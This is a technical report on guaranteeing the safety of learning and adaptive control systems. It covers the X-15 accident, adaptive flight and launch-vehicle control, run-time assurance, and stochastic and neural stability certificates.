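Major Michael Adams launched at 10:30:07. The times that follow are from *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* by Barshi, Statler and Orr. At 10:31:07, near 90,000 feet, the motor of an experiment in the right wingtip began to arc in the thin air. According to NASA (2015), the motor was a commercial part that had flown without trouble at lower altitudes, but nobody had tested it for this altitude. The arcing sent electrical noise into the aircraft's systems for almost three minutes.

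The noise held down the MH-96's gain, which the system also used in place of a measurement of air density. A high gain implied that the air was too thin for the tail to control the aircraft, so the MH-96 armed small rocket thrusters when the average gain rose above 90% of its maximum and disarmed them when it fell below 60%. As Thompson and Welsh reconstruct the flight, the automatic thrusters were therefore off most of the time the aircraft was outside the atmosphere. Adams had no cockpit indicator showing that they were off.

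Adams had also switched his main attitude instrument to a mode that pilots used only occasionally. When he took manual control of the thrusters at 10:33:05, he apparently read the instrument as if it were in its usual mode, and he turned the aircraft further from its heading. At 10:33:25, ground control told him he was in "real good shape". By about 240,000 feet the X-15 was flying sideways, and at 10:34:01 he reported a spin.

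Large commands and rapid rotation now masked the signals that would have reduced the gains, so all the gains rose to their maximum. The rotation also triggered a circuit designed to detect a broken gyroscope, and the circuit cut off the yaw damping. At 10:34:30, at about 120,000 feet, the aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. With the pitch gain still at its maximum, the control loop became unstable as the air thickened. The tail swept back and forth through 20 degrees about once every 1.5 seconds, moving as fast as it could, which left no effective control in pitch or roll. The X-15 began to break up at 10:34:54.

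### Would a stability proof have saved the aircraft?

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, used simulation to look for the answer. They modelled the aircraft, reconstructed the MH-96 and replaced the pilot with an automatic controller for altitude and speed. Eighty seconds into the flight, they cut the right tail surface's effectiveness by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated X-15 drifted off its heading, dived and spun, and the gain system oscillated. The simulated aircraft never recovered from the spin, whereas Adams did.

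They then replaced the MH-96 with a design that combines conventional gains, computed in advance at ten points along the trajectory, with an adaptive term whose update rule comes from a Lyapunov function. A bound on the parameters prevents drift. The rule also subtracts the part of the tracking error caused by a surface reaching the end of its travel, so that the controller does not adapt to it. With the same 80% loss, the simulated aircraft completes its flight. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) is the journal version of this work. The underlying theorem, from *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* (Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky), guarantees that all signals stay bounded if the commands vary slowly enough.

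The conference paper claims that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have ended safely with modern controllers. A simulation of one trajectory with one failure falls far short of supporting that claim. Thompson and Welsh, who worked from recorded flight data, describe noise that lowered the gains and disarmed the thrusters, but no lasting 80% loss on one side. The paper's actuator model limits how far the surfaces can move but gives no limit on their speed, and the surfaces hit their speed limit in the final dive. The new controller also uses the angles of attack and sideslip, and NASA considered the X-15's indications of both unreliable at high altitude.

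In simulation, the new controller handled the loss of most of one surface much better than the reconstructed MH-96. Such a result can show that a design copes with a failure its authors chose to model, but not that this failure actually occurred. The simulation also has no pilot who might misread an instrument.

Jeb Orr, a control engineer who served on a NASA review of the accident, and his co-authors explain the accident differently. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, sought to explain how both the aircraft's systems and the people involved had failed. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, emphasise failures of electrical power, flight control and instruments, and a poorly designed interface. Barshi and colleagues blame the untested motor and the lack of any warning to the pilot, Adams, and believe ground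 control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it. The original investigators had speculated that Adams was prone to disorientation, but Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that this affected him during the climb or the planned manoeuvres.

Both accounts of the last half minute attribute the break-up to the oscillation that the MH-96 induced, and Barshi and colleagues think Adams would probably have prevented it by switching the system off. The accounts disagree about what put the aircraft into the spin, and the review is more convincing on this point because it follows the recorded sequence of faults. A better adaptive law might have prevented the final oscillation, but it would not have repaired the display or stopped the arcing.

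Orr's team analysed the oscillation with *describing functions*, a pencil-and-paper method that treats a nonlinear component as a gain and a phase shift that vary with the signal's size. Orr told NASA that engineers who relied only on simulation might have missed the oscillation.

### Neural networks on an F-15

NASA tried again in the 2000s with a modified F-15, hoping that a controller could adapt to damage. Nguyen's *Robust Optimal Adaptive Control Method with Large Adaptive Gain* traces the controller's design to work by Rysdyk and Calise. The controller inverts an approximate model of the aircraft to find the control-surface deflections that should produce the desired motion. A neural network, whose weights change in flight, adds a correction for the model's errors.

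Proofs for this kind of controller write the unknown part of the dynamics as

f(x) = Θ*ᵀΦ(x) + ε(x),

where Φ(x) is a list of fixed functions, Θ* is the unknown ideal set of weights and ε(x) is the error that remains even with those weights. If ε is small over a bounded region of states, a suitable update rule keeps the tracking error and the weights bounded. A network can meet this condition only within the region its designers chose, so somebody must also ensure that the aircraft stays there. The proof takes no account of bending structures, slow actuators or the pilot.

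John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes of NASA reported in 2007 on flights in which software simulated a jammed tail surface. Turning on the controller's neural network generally improved the pitch response, but the aircraft tended to develop roll oscillations that the pilot and the controller together sustained. Because pilots also adapt, a pilot and an adaptive controller can work against each other. The testers relied on limits to the network's authority and on a conventional controller they could switch back to.

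Nguyen also mentions that the Air Force and Boeing have run numerous flight tests of adaptive control on guided bombs. A bomb has no pilot to interact with the controller, and a failed test costs much less than it would with a piloted aircraft.

### L1 adaptive control

Fast learning corrects errors quickly but produces rapid oscillations in the control signal. *L1 adaptive control*, developed by Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan, estimates the unknown effects very fast and passes the correction through a low-pass filter, so only its slower part reaches the actuators. Its theorems give a bound on how far the response can depart from an ideal one, including during the first moments, if the designer knows limits on the unknown effects and chooses a suitable filter.

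A small example shows what very fast estimation does. Let the plant be dy/dt = −y + u + σ, with an unknown disturbance σ. If the estimate of σ is practically perfect, it equals dy/dt + y − u. Sending its negative through a filter of bandwidth ω gives du/dt = −ωu − ω(dy/dt + y − u), in which the terms in u cancel. The result is

u = −ω(y + ∫y dt),

an ordinary industrial controller with fixed coefficients. Critics, including Petros Ioannou and Annaswamy, argued in 2014 that the filter offers no advantage over older adaptive laws. The example supports part of their case, though a control engineer may be glad to end up with something whose stability margins are easy to compute.

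NASA flew an L1 controller on a small remotely piloted model of an airliner around 2010, and Hovakimyan's group later tested one on a Learjet whose computers could imitate aircraft that were damaged or handled badly. The group reported that the controller restored good handling in many of these cases. The testers required a safety pilot on the Learjet who could take over, although the theorems did not depend on one.

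### Learn-to-Fly

NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, in the late 2010s, went further and tried to do without the usual wind-tunnel model. A small unmanned aircraft moved each control surface with a mixture of gentle sinusoids, using different frequencies for each surface. These movements supplied the persistent excitation that normal flying lacks. An onboard program fitted an aerodynamic model to the aircraft's response, and the controller adjusted as the model improved.

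The project reported successful flights with several subscale vehicles, including unpowered gliders. Any stability proof for such a controller depends on the accuracy of a model fitted a few seconds earlier, and a glider may reach the ground before the model is accurate. Testers limited the consequences of a failure by using small, uncrewed aircraft.

### An adaptive gain for rockets

Launch vehicles have brought the MH-96's idea back in a more cautious form. Orr and VanZwieten, in *Robust, Practical Adaptive Control for Launch Vehicles*, start with a conventional controller and multiply its output by a total gain k_T = k₀ + k_a. The fixed part k₀ sets the minimum, and the adaptive part follows

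dk_a/dt = a·e²·(k_max − k_a)/k_max − α·k_a·y_s − β(k_T − 1).

The first term raises the gain when the rocket departs from its reference model by an error e, and fades as k_a approaches its ceiling. The second lowers the gain when the rocket begins to shake, using y_s, a measure of unwanted high-frequency activity in the control signal. The last, a leakage term, pulls the total gain back to 1, where the conventional controller acts alone. If the rocket would remain stable with twice its normal gain, the designers might choose k₀ = 0.5 and k_max = 1.5, so that the total gain stays between 0.5 and 2.

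The MH-96 operated at the edge of instability, whereas this law is meant to do almost nothing on a normal flight and to help only when something has gone wrong. Its digital filters also avoid the saturation that disrupted the older system's sensing. But the gain ceiling does not prove stability, because Orr and VanZwieten allow designers to set it slightly above the nominal rocket's limit and rely on the second term to reduce the gain. They present no general theorem for the full vehicle, preferring a design whose behaviour engineers can relate to established stability margins.

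In 2013, NASA tested the adaptive control algorithm for its Space Launch System rocket on an F/A-18 that imitated the rocket's slow rotation over more than 100 trajectories, some with severe simulated faults. The rocket first flew in November 2022, on the uncrewed Artemis I mission. A successful launch is good evidence that the adaptive law does no harm, but little evidence that it can save the rocket when something fails, because a normal flight doesn't test that.

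### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also leave the learning controller unproven and rely on something simpler for safety. Lui Sha's *Simplex architecture*, the classic form of *run-time assurance*, has an advanced controller, a trusted backup and a monitor that decides which of them controls the machine. The designer first finds a set of states from which the backup is sure to keep the system safe. At each check, the monitor determines whether the advanced controller could take the system out of this set before the next check. If so, it switches to the backup while recovery is still possible.

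The cart from the beginning of this report is moving towards the wall at 1 m/s, and its motor can accelerate or brake it at 1 m/s². It needs 0.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the advanced controller could accelerate the cart towards the wall for 0.1 seconds before the next check. The cart would travel 0.105 metres and reach 1.1 m/s, from which it needs 0.605 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch to braking when less than 0.71 metres remain. The proof covers any advanced controller, however badly trained, but it depends on the brakes and sensors working and the model of the cart being accurate. Unlike a safety filter, the monitor replaces the advanced controller entirely when it switches.

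The condition for switching to the backup needs as much care as the backup itself. On the X-15, the gyroscope monitor worked as designed and removed the yaw damping during a spin.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which entered service on the US Air Force's F-16s in 2014, has the best operational record. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled upright and pulled up now, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When further delay would bring the path too close to the ground, the system takes control, performs the manoeuvre and returns control to the pilot. Its designers ranked avoiding collisions third, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot, because pilots would switch off a system that interrupted them needlessly.

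Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, has credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Nobody can rerun those flights without it, but some of the pilots had lost consciousness in a dive and would almost certainly have crashed. The evidence comes from testing and service rather than a Lyapunov proof, and in these cases the system was backing up human pilots, not learned controllers. Learned controllers have less of a flight record. In 2023, machine-learning agents flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, said the safety pilots on board never had to switch the agents off during the dogfights.

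### Why certification is difficult

Regulators usually ask for *stability margins*, which measure how far a loop is from instability. For a crewed rocket, a typical rule requires the loop to stay stable if its gain doubles or if its signals lag by an extra 30 degrees. Nguyen points out that no standard tool computes such margins for nonlinear adaptive controllers, and considers this a major barrier to certification.

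Like the MIT rule, adaptive laws designed with a Lyapunov function tolerate less delay as the signal grows. Let the error e obey de/dt = −e + φ(θ − θ*), where φ is the signal, and let the parameter update be dθ/dt = −γφe. With γ = 100 and φ = 1, the loop tolerates the parameter taking effect up to 0.010 seconds late, and doubling φ cuts this to 0.0025 seconds. The margin depends on what the pilot is doing, so a single figure in a certificate would mean little. Orr and VanZwieten add that even a mathematically rigorous adaptive law can look like a black box to the engineer who has to approve it.

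In its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance, the US Federal Aviation Administration distinguishes *learned* systems, whose training ends before they enter service, from *learning* systems, which continue to change. It proposes to gain experience step by step, starting with simpler, less critical uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency makes a similar distinction in its 2024 guidance, which covers models trained in advance and then frozen, but excludes learning in operation. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first detailed regulatory proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation.

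A frozen network avoids parameter drift, but its developers still have to show what it will do in states they never tested. A run-time monitor paired with a backup controller can reduce that burden, because both can be certified by conventional methods. ASTM International, a standards body, has published a practice for unmanned aircraft based on this principle.

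## What can be guaranteed when the system is random?

Most of the proofs so far cover every disturbance up to some known size. This works poorly for a drone in gusty wind, because wind speed has no fixed maximum, and a drone that had to withstand the worst gust of the century on every flight might never take off. But engineers often know roughly how likely a gust of each strength is, and *stochastic control* uses this knowledge to give guarantees about averages and probabilities.

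### Minimising an expected cost

Let x be the distance from a target, u a correction and w random noise with mean zero and variance σ², independent from step to step:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t).

Suppose each step costs x² + u², so that both errors and corrections are expensive. Nobody can fix the best sequence of corrections in advance, because each one should depend on the noise that has arrived by then. Richard Bellman's *dynamic programming*, from the 1950s, solves the problem backwards. The *value function* J_t(x) is the lowest expected cost from step t to the end for a system that is now at x. It satisfies

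J_t(x) = min over u of { x² + u² + E[J_{t+1}(x + u + w)] },

where E denotes the average over the noise. The cost of the last step is known, which gives J for the step before it, and so on back to the start.

After many backward steps, the part of J that depends on x settles at V = 1.618x², and the best correction settles at u = −0.618x. Under this controller, V changes by an average of −1.382x² + 1.618σ² per step. On average, it therefore falls when the state is far from the target and rises when the state is close, because noise keeps pushing the state away. A value function is almost a Lyapunov function, and *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies this connection.

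### An optimal controller with no margin

The same calculation works for linear systems with many states. If the sensors are also noisy and all the noise follows a Gaussian bell curve, engineers call the problem *linear-quadratic-Gaussian* (LQG) control. The optimal controller estimates the state with a Kalman filter, which combines the model's prediction with each new measurement, and then acts as if the estimate were correct.

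When a controller can measure every state exactly, the optimal design keeps the loop stable as long as the actuator is more than half as strong as the model assumes, with no upper limit. John Doyle's 1978 paper, *Guaranteed Margins for LQG Regulators*, showed that no such guarantee holds when the controller has to rely on an estimate of the state.

His counterexample has two states and one sensor, which measures x₁ with noise of intensity 1:

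dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w, dx₂/dt = x₂ + m·u + w.

The designer assumes that the actuator's strength m is 1, penalises q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and gives the disturbance w an intensity s. With f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + s), the closed loop can be stable only if

1 − (m − 1)·f·d > 0.

For q = s = 60, both f and d equal 10, so the loop goes unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger or about 7% weaker than assumed. Larger values of q and s shrink these margins towards zero.

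The controller is optimal for its noise model, but that model does not cover errors in m. The effect of such an error, like that of other unmodelled dynamics, grows with the signals in the loop. Assuming more disturbance noise makes this example worse, even though it might seem cautious. Many LQG controllers work well in practice, but their designers have to check the margins separately.

### Bounding the chance of ever failing

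Harold Kushner's 1967 book *Stochastic Stability and Control* developed the random counterpart of Lyapunov's method. Instead of requiring V to fall at every step, it requires that V does not rise on average:

E[V(x(t+1))] ≤ V(x(t)), whatever the present state x(t).

The successive values of V then form a *supermartingale*. Any single step may still raise V.

If V is non-negative everywhere and at least 1 at every unsafe state, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most V(x(0)). To prove this, suppose the system freezes when it first becomes unsafe. V stays constant from then on, so its average still never rises, and after t steps the average is at most V(x(0)). V is at least 1 in every run that has failed and at least 0 in the others, so the fraction of failed runs is no greater than this average. The fraction is therefore at most V(x(0)) for every t, which means the probability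 of ever failing has the same bound. For example, if V starts at 0.01, the chance of ever failing is at most 1%.

The argument is a form of an inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939. *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (Abate, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) proves it in a different way that also explains when the bound is tight. The true failure probability, as a function of the starting state, is the smallest function that satisfies all the conditions, so any other certificate overestimates it.

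A valid certificate can overestimate the probability of failure by many orders of magnitude. In one test program, a robot starts at x = 10 and at each step moves either 2 back or 1 forward, with equal probability. It stops once x is below 0 and fails if x exceeds 100. The best linear certificate gives a failure probability of at most 9.9%, and a small neural network lowers this to 2.7%. The function V = 1.618^(x−100) stays constant on average, because ½·1.618⁻² + ½·1.618 = 1, and gives a bound of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The network's bound is therefore valid but at least 17 orders of magnitude too high.

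### Small chances add up

For many systems, no certificate of this kind can exist. One example is the loop x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), where w is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 and the system is unsafe when |x| ≥ 1. Because Gaussian noise has no largest value, the state is certain to reach the unsafe region if the system runs forever.

Engineers can still bound the risk over a limited time. If V may rise on average by at most c per step, the same argument gives

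probability of failure within N steps ≤ V(x(0)) + cN.

With V(x(0)) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 11% after 1,000 steps and reaches 100% after 9,900, at which point it guarantees nothing. In 2012, Jacob Steinhardt and Russ Tedrake built on Kushner's work to verify nonlinear systems over finite times with this kind of bound.

The bound again depends heavily on the choice of V. For the loop above, V = x² rises by 0.01 per step on average at x = 0, so its bound on the probability of failure reaches 1 within 100 steps and is no longer informative. V = exp(14(x² − 1)) never rises by more than about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ per step on average, so the probability of failure over 10,000 steps from x = 0 is at most 0.16%.

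Planning programs often use *chance constraints* instead, which require a limit to hold with at least some stated probability. If the error in a predicted position is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1, a planner can keep x below 1 with 99.99% probability by aiming no higher than 0.63. But a constraint that applies to each step separately is much weaker than one that applies to the whole journey. With a failure chance of 0.0001 at each of 10,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is

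1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%.

If the steps are not independent, the total chance of failure can range from 0.01%, when the steps all fail or all succeed together, to 100%, when no run has more than one failure. To keep the total below 1% however the steps depend on each other, the planner can allow a failure chance of one in a million per step and aim no higher than 0.52.

Another program from Abate and colleagues must complete ten units of work on unreliable hardware. Each pass has a 0.1% chance of a fault and otherwise an even chance of completing a unit. The job takes about twenty passes, and the exact probability of a fault before it ends is 1.98%. The published upper bounds are between 1.81% and 1.95%, but a valid upper bound can't be below the true probability. The program they tested probably differs slightly from the one they printed. If the count started at 1 instead of 0, for example,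 the true probability would be 1.78%, which is below all the published bounds. Even a small difference like this matters because a certificate covers only the exact model that the verifier received.

### Noise in continuous time

Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas brought these bounds to barrier certificates in the 2000s, for systems of the form

dX = f(X)dt + g(X)dW,

where W is *Brownian motion*, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. For a single state, a function B of X changes on average at the rate

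f·B′ + ½g²·B″.

The second term comes from the noise, which raises the average of any function that curves upwards. A *stochastic barrier certificate* is a non-negative function B that is at least 1 on the unsafe set and whose average rate of change is never positive elsewhere. Unlike the barrier function h, B is large where there is danger. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most B(X(0)).

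Neustroev, Giacobbe and Lukina (2025), in *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates*, give an example in which noise has a surprising effect:

dX = 0.4X dt + σX dW.

In the Itô equation dX = 0.4X dt + σX dW, σ sets the strength of the noise. Without noise, X grows exponentially. If σ exceeds about 0.89, X tends to zero with probability one. At σ = 1, the function |X|^0.2 stays constant on average, so a path that starts at X = 1 has a 100^(−0.2), or about 40%, chance of reaching 100 before it dies away. The average of X still grows as e^(0.4t), because a few paths become huge. Anyone who calls a random system "stable" therefore has to specify whether they mean its typical paths or its averages.

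The simplest version of the safety filter, which requires the average rate of change of h to stay above −γh, also fails to guarantee safety under noise. Even when the average motion at the edge of the safe set points inward, noise can carry the state across. Oswin So, Andrew Clark and Chuchu Fan showed in 2023 that a published guarantee of safety with probability one, based on this kind of condition, was false.

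### Reaching a target as well

Researchers can prove that a random system reaches a target by finding a *ranking supermartingale*, a non-negative function V of the state that falls on average by at least ε at every step outside the target. Since the expected total fall cannot exceed V's starting value, the expected time to reach the target is at most V(x(0))/ε. If V starts at 5 and ε = 0.1, the system needs at most 50 steps on average, and the chance that it needs 500 or more is at most 10%.

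Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, trained neural networks as ranking supermartingales for systems with neural controllers. They proved stability with probability one and bounded the time the systems take to settle. Ordinary stochastic Lyapunov functions do not provide such a bound.

A *reach-avoid* guarantee combines the two aims: with probability at least p, the system reaches its target before it enters the unsafe set. A certificate for this guarantee can use a function h that is at most 1 on the target, at most 0 on the unsafe set, and never falls on average elsewhere, but it also needs some way to rule out endless waiting. Otherwise, the starting value of h may not be a lower bound on the probability of success. For example, a cart that stands still forever outside the target meets the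 conditions on h with h = 1 at every safe state, but its probability of success is zero.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification*, compared five conditions that do this.

| Condition | How it rules out endless waiting | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Separate functions for safety and progress | The progress function falls by at least ε per step on average | The system must have a positive chance of staying safe forever |
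| Additive reach-avoid supermartingale | The same function proves safety and falls by at least ε | The state must be unable to leave some known set, whatever the noise |
| Multiplicative reach-avoid supermartingale | The function shrinks by a fixed factor per step on average | Same as for the additive form |
| Discounted function | h ≤ λE[h(next state)], with λ below 1 | Someone must choose λ |
| Two linked functions | A second, bounded function rises on average by at least h | The search must find both functions together |

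Discounting works because each step before a run reaches the target multiplies the contribution of future states by λ. After many steps that contribution shrinks toward zero, so only runs that have reached the target can account for the starting value of h.

Gaussian noise eventually drives a system out of any bounded safe set, so a system may be likely to reach its target even though it cannot stay safe forever. Separate functions for safety and progress cannot prove anything useful about such a system. The additive and multiplicative forms, which Žikelić and his co-authors introduced in 2023, need a set that the state can never leave, and many systems have none. The discounted and linked conditions require neither permanent safety nor such a set. Under these conditions, for a single starting state, a certificate exists for every p below the true probability, although finding one may be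 hard. *Sufficient and Necessary Smooth Barrier-like Conditions for Continuous-Time Stochastic Reach-Avoid Verification* (2026) addresses the same question in continuous time.

Cao and colleagues tested the conditions on four systems, each with two state variables. They searched for polynomial certificates by convex optimisation, and for neural ones by alternating between training a network and looking for states where it fails. Convex optimisation did better when the dynamics were polynomial. On one system it proved a 65% chance of success in about 18 seconds with a polynomial of degree 16, while the neural method found no certificate. On another system, which is linear, it proved 80% in under a second, while networks with two layers of eight neurons took 14 to 65 seconds. Convex optimisation could not handle the fourth system, which resembles a pendulum and contains a sine, but neural certificates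 with the discounted or linked conditions proved a 60% chance of success there in 47 to 184 seconds. Neural certificates with separate safety and progress functions failed on every system.

A probability of 60% or 80% would not satisfy a safety engineer, but these figures come from the thresholds chosen for the experiments, not from a limit of the theory. The experiments are more useful for comparing the conditions. They favour the discounted and linked forms and give little reason to use a neural certificate where a polynomial is sufficient.

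### What neural supermartingales have proved

Abate and colleagues tested 17 small programs, using networks of at most four neurons. Their method found a valid certificate in at least eight of ten attempts on every program except one, where one of its two variants failed. Four programs had no linear certificate. For a robot moving along a road beside a cliff, the network lowered the bound on the chance of falling from 45% to about 6%. The network method took two and a half minutes, while the linear method took a tenth of a second.

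Neustroev and colleagues obtained what they describe as the first formally verified neural supermartingales for continuous-time systems. They tested an inverted pendulum under a neural controller and a two-dimensional version of the noisy growth process above, with a controller that pulls it towards zero. For each, they required a 90% chance of reaching a target region safely and a 90% chance of staying there afterwards. The verifier divided the pendulum's states into 160,000 cells and computed bounds for each cell. They ran the checks on a laptop. Training for the pendulum needed about 3 checks, which took 15 seconds each on average, and training for the other system needed about 11, at 21 seconds each.

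The claim that the pendulum stays in its target region is doubtful. The theory assumes that the noise vanishes at the resting point, but the noise acting on this pendulum has constant strength. Because the motor has limited torque, a long enough run of unfavourable noise will eventually push the pendulum out of any bounded region. Each time it leaves the centre of the target, it may have only a small chance of reaching the edge, but it will keep leaving the centre indefinitely. This problem does not affect the guarantee that the pendulum reaches the target safely.

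Neural certificates are also harder to learn when the required probability p is very high. The additive form requires V to be at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set. For p = 0.999999, V must rise from 1 to a million, which a network can represent only with very steep slopes. Thom Badings and colleagues proposed in 2025 to learn the logarithm of V instead, which needs to rise only from 0 to about 14.

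Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control*, extended the method to more complicated requirements, such as returning to a charging station again and again without ever entering a forbidden area. Their certificate has one function for safety and another for progress. The safety part also uses a limit on how much V can change in one step. Suppose V is at most η < 0 at the start and non-negative on the unsafe set. If it falls by at least ε per step on average, and its possible changes lie in an interval of length M, then

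probability of failure ≤ exp(8εη/M²).

This helps greatly for the robot that starts at x = 10 and fails beyond 100. With V = x − 100, we have η = −90, ε = 0.5 and M = 3, so the bound is e^(−40), or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. A straight line is therefore an excellent certificate for this robot. The 9.9% bound also came from a straight line, but it used an inequality that ignores the limited step size. That inequality gives a good bound only with a steep curve such as 1.618^(x−100). The network could not follow such a curve closely because it had only three neurons, so its graph consisted of a few straight pieces.

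Henzinger and colleagues automated the search for proofs when polynomials can describe both the system and its controller, and tested their method on random walks. Like the other neural and polynomial methods here, it has so far produced proofs only for systems with very few states.

### When the noise model is wrong

All of these proofs take the distribution of the noise as given, and the discrete-time ones assume that each step's noise is independent of the last. Neither assumption is easy to check, and small errors can have large effects.

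In the loop x(t+1) = 0.8x(t) + w(t), the state settles into a distribution with a standard deviation of 0.167, so the limit at 1 is six standard deviations away. The chance that the state is past the limit at any given step is about 1 in 500 million. If the noise is 50% stronger than assumed, the limit is only four standard deviations away and the chance rises to about 1 in 16,000, more than 30,000 times higher. The certificate exp(14(x² − 1)) then stops working, because it rises on average when x is large.

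A guarantee can fail just as badly when the noise is dependent between steps, even if its strength is exactly right. Suppose w is drawn once from the same Gaussian distribution and then stays constant, like a steady wind. The state moves towards 5w, and the probability that it passes the limit is 4.6%, compared with at most 0.002% over 10,000 steps with independent noise. A histogram of w collected over many flights would look the same in both cases.

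Designers can guard against an inaccurate noise model by requiring the certificate's conditions to hold for a whole family of noise distributions, but the resulting bound is weaker. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (2026) treats a related problem, in which the probabilities in a model of sequential decisions depend on parameters. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) concerns checks during operation, when a mismatch between the model and the real system might become apparent.

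Testing alone can rarely confirm that a failure probability is very small. If a system completes 30,000 independent steps without a failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most about 0.0001 per step. A system with that rate would still have about a 63% chance of at least one failure over the next 10,000 steps.

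## How is a certificate found and checked for a neural network controller?

A few lines of algebra were enough to find and check a certificate for the cart. When a controller has hundreds of weights, engineers use computers for both steps. Usually one program proposes a certificate and another checks it.

### Sums of squares

The older method searches among polynomials. It is hard in general to show that a polynomial is never negative, but easy if it is a sum of squares. For example,

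x⁴ − 2x²y + 2y² = (x² − y)² + y²

cannot be negative for any x and y. In 2000, Pablo Parrilo's doctoral thesis turned the search for such expressions into a practical tool. An engineer writes V as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and requires both V and −dV/dt to be sums of squares, with a small margin to keep them positive away from the target. If the controller is fixed, this is a convex problem called a *semidefinite program*, which standard software can solve.

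To prove stability over a limited region, the program also searches for multipliers. For dx/dt = −x + x³ and V = x²/2,

−dV/dt = x²(1 − x²),

which is a square times a quantity that is positive for |x| < 1. V therefore falls throughout that interval except at the target. The expression serves as both the certificate and its proof, apart from rounding errors in the software.

The method requires a polynomial model. Dawson and colleagues say researchers turned to neural networks because of this restriction and because the method scales poorly to systems with many state variables. An engineer can sometimes replace a sine and cosine with two extra variables whose squares sum to 1, but networks and many sensors have no such simple form. If the controller is also unknown, its coefficients multiply those of V, and the problem is no longer convex.

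Some stable systems have no polynomial certificate at all. In 2011, Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Parrilo gave the example

dx/dt = −x + xy, dy/dt = −y.

Every trajectory converges to the origin, but a large y first makes x grow by a factor that is exponential in y. No polynomial V can keep decreasing during that growth, but V = ln(1 + x²) + y² does.

### Training a certificate

A neural network can represent a much wider range of functions. It takes the state as input and returns V(x), while the controller may be a second network. Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, a method first presented in 2019, train V and the controller together. They draw N states and reduce

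(1/N) · Σ [max(0, −V(xᵢ)) + max(0, dV/dt(xᵢ))] + V(0)²,

where dV/dt depends on the controller. Each term is zero where its condition holds and grows with the size of the violation. A barrier function can be trained in the same way, with penalties for h < 0 at states that should be safe, for h ≥ 0 at unsafe states, and for dh/dt < −γh.

Designers can also build some conditions into the network. With the target at 0, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, use

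V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + |Mx|,

where φ is a network and M is an invertible matrix. This V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, whatever the weights, so only its decrease remains to be checked. They also subtract the controller network's output at the target, which guarantees that the target is a resting point.

### Why zero loss is not a proof

*Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives the basic reason for a separate check: training uses samples, but the physical states form a continuum. Consider the closed loop

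dx/dt = −x + b(x) for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1,

where the controller has learned a spike b of height 1 and width 0.001 at x = 0.5. Three neurons are enough to produce such a spike. With V = x², the condition fails only where b(x) > x, which is about one four-thousandth of the interval. A thousand random samples have a 78% chance of missing it, in which case the loss is exactly zero. But a state that starts at 0.9 has to pass through 0.5 to reach the target, and it gets stuck at the edge of the spike. So does every other state that starts to the right of it, which is a quarter of the interval.

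Samples can support a proof when combined with a bound on how steep the functions are. If dV/dt changes by at most L per unit of distance and is below −Lh/2 at grid points a distance h apart, it is also negative between them. The verifiers below use a more refined version of this idea.

### The loop between learner and falsifier

Chang and colleagues pair the training program with a *falsifier*, which searches the whole region for a state that violates the conditions. Any state it finds goes into the training data, and training resumes. The loop ends when the falsifier shows that no violation remains. Researchers call this scheme *counterexample-guided inductive synthesis*.

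The falsifier is dReal, a *satisfiability solver*. It takes the statement "x is in the region, and either V(x) ≤ 0 or dV/dt ≥ 0" and checks whether any real x makes it true. No program can exactly decide all statements of this kind when they contain sines and exponentials, so dReal works with a small tolerance δ. Its "no solution" results are always correct, but a state it returns as a solution may only come close to violating the conditions. Such false alarms are harmless because they only add training points.

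Chang and colleagues tested the method on four systems. For an inverted pendulum, training took 25.5 seconds and the check took 0.6 seconds, and the conditions held within a distance of 6 from the upright position. For a two-link robot with four state variables, training took 6,000 seconds and the check took 458 seconds. The regions of attraction were three to six times as large as those of standard linear controllers.

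These figures overstate the guarantees. The solver did not check a small ball around the target, of radius 0.2 for the pendulum and 0.1 for the other systems, because V and dV/dt both approach zero there. For the two-link robot and a six-state ducted fan, Chang and colleagues also relaxed the conditions slightly to avoid numerical problems in dReal. The controllers were almost always linear, so the neural networks mostly served as certificates rather than controllers.

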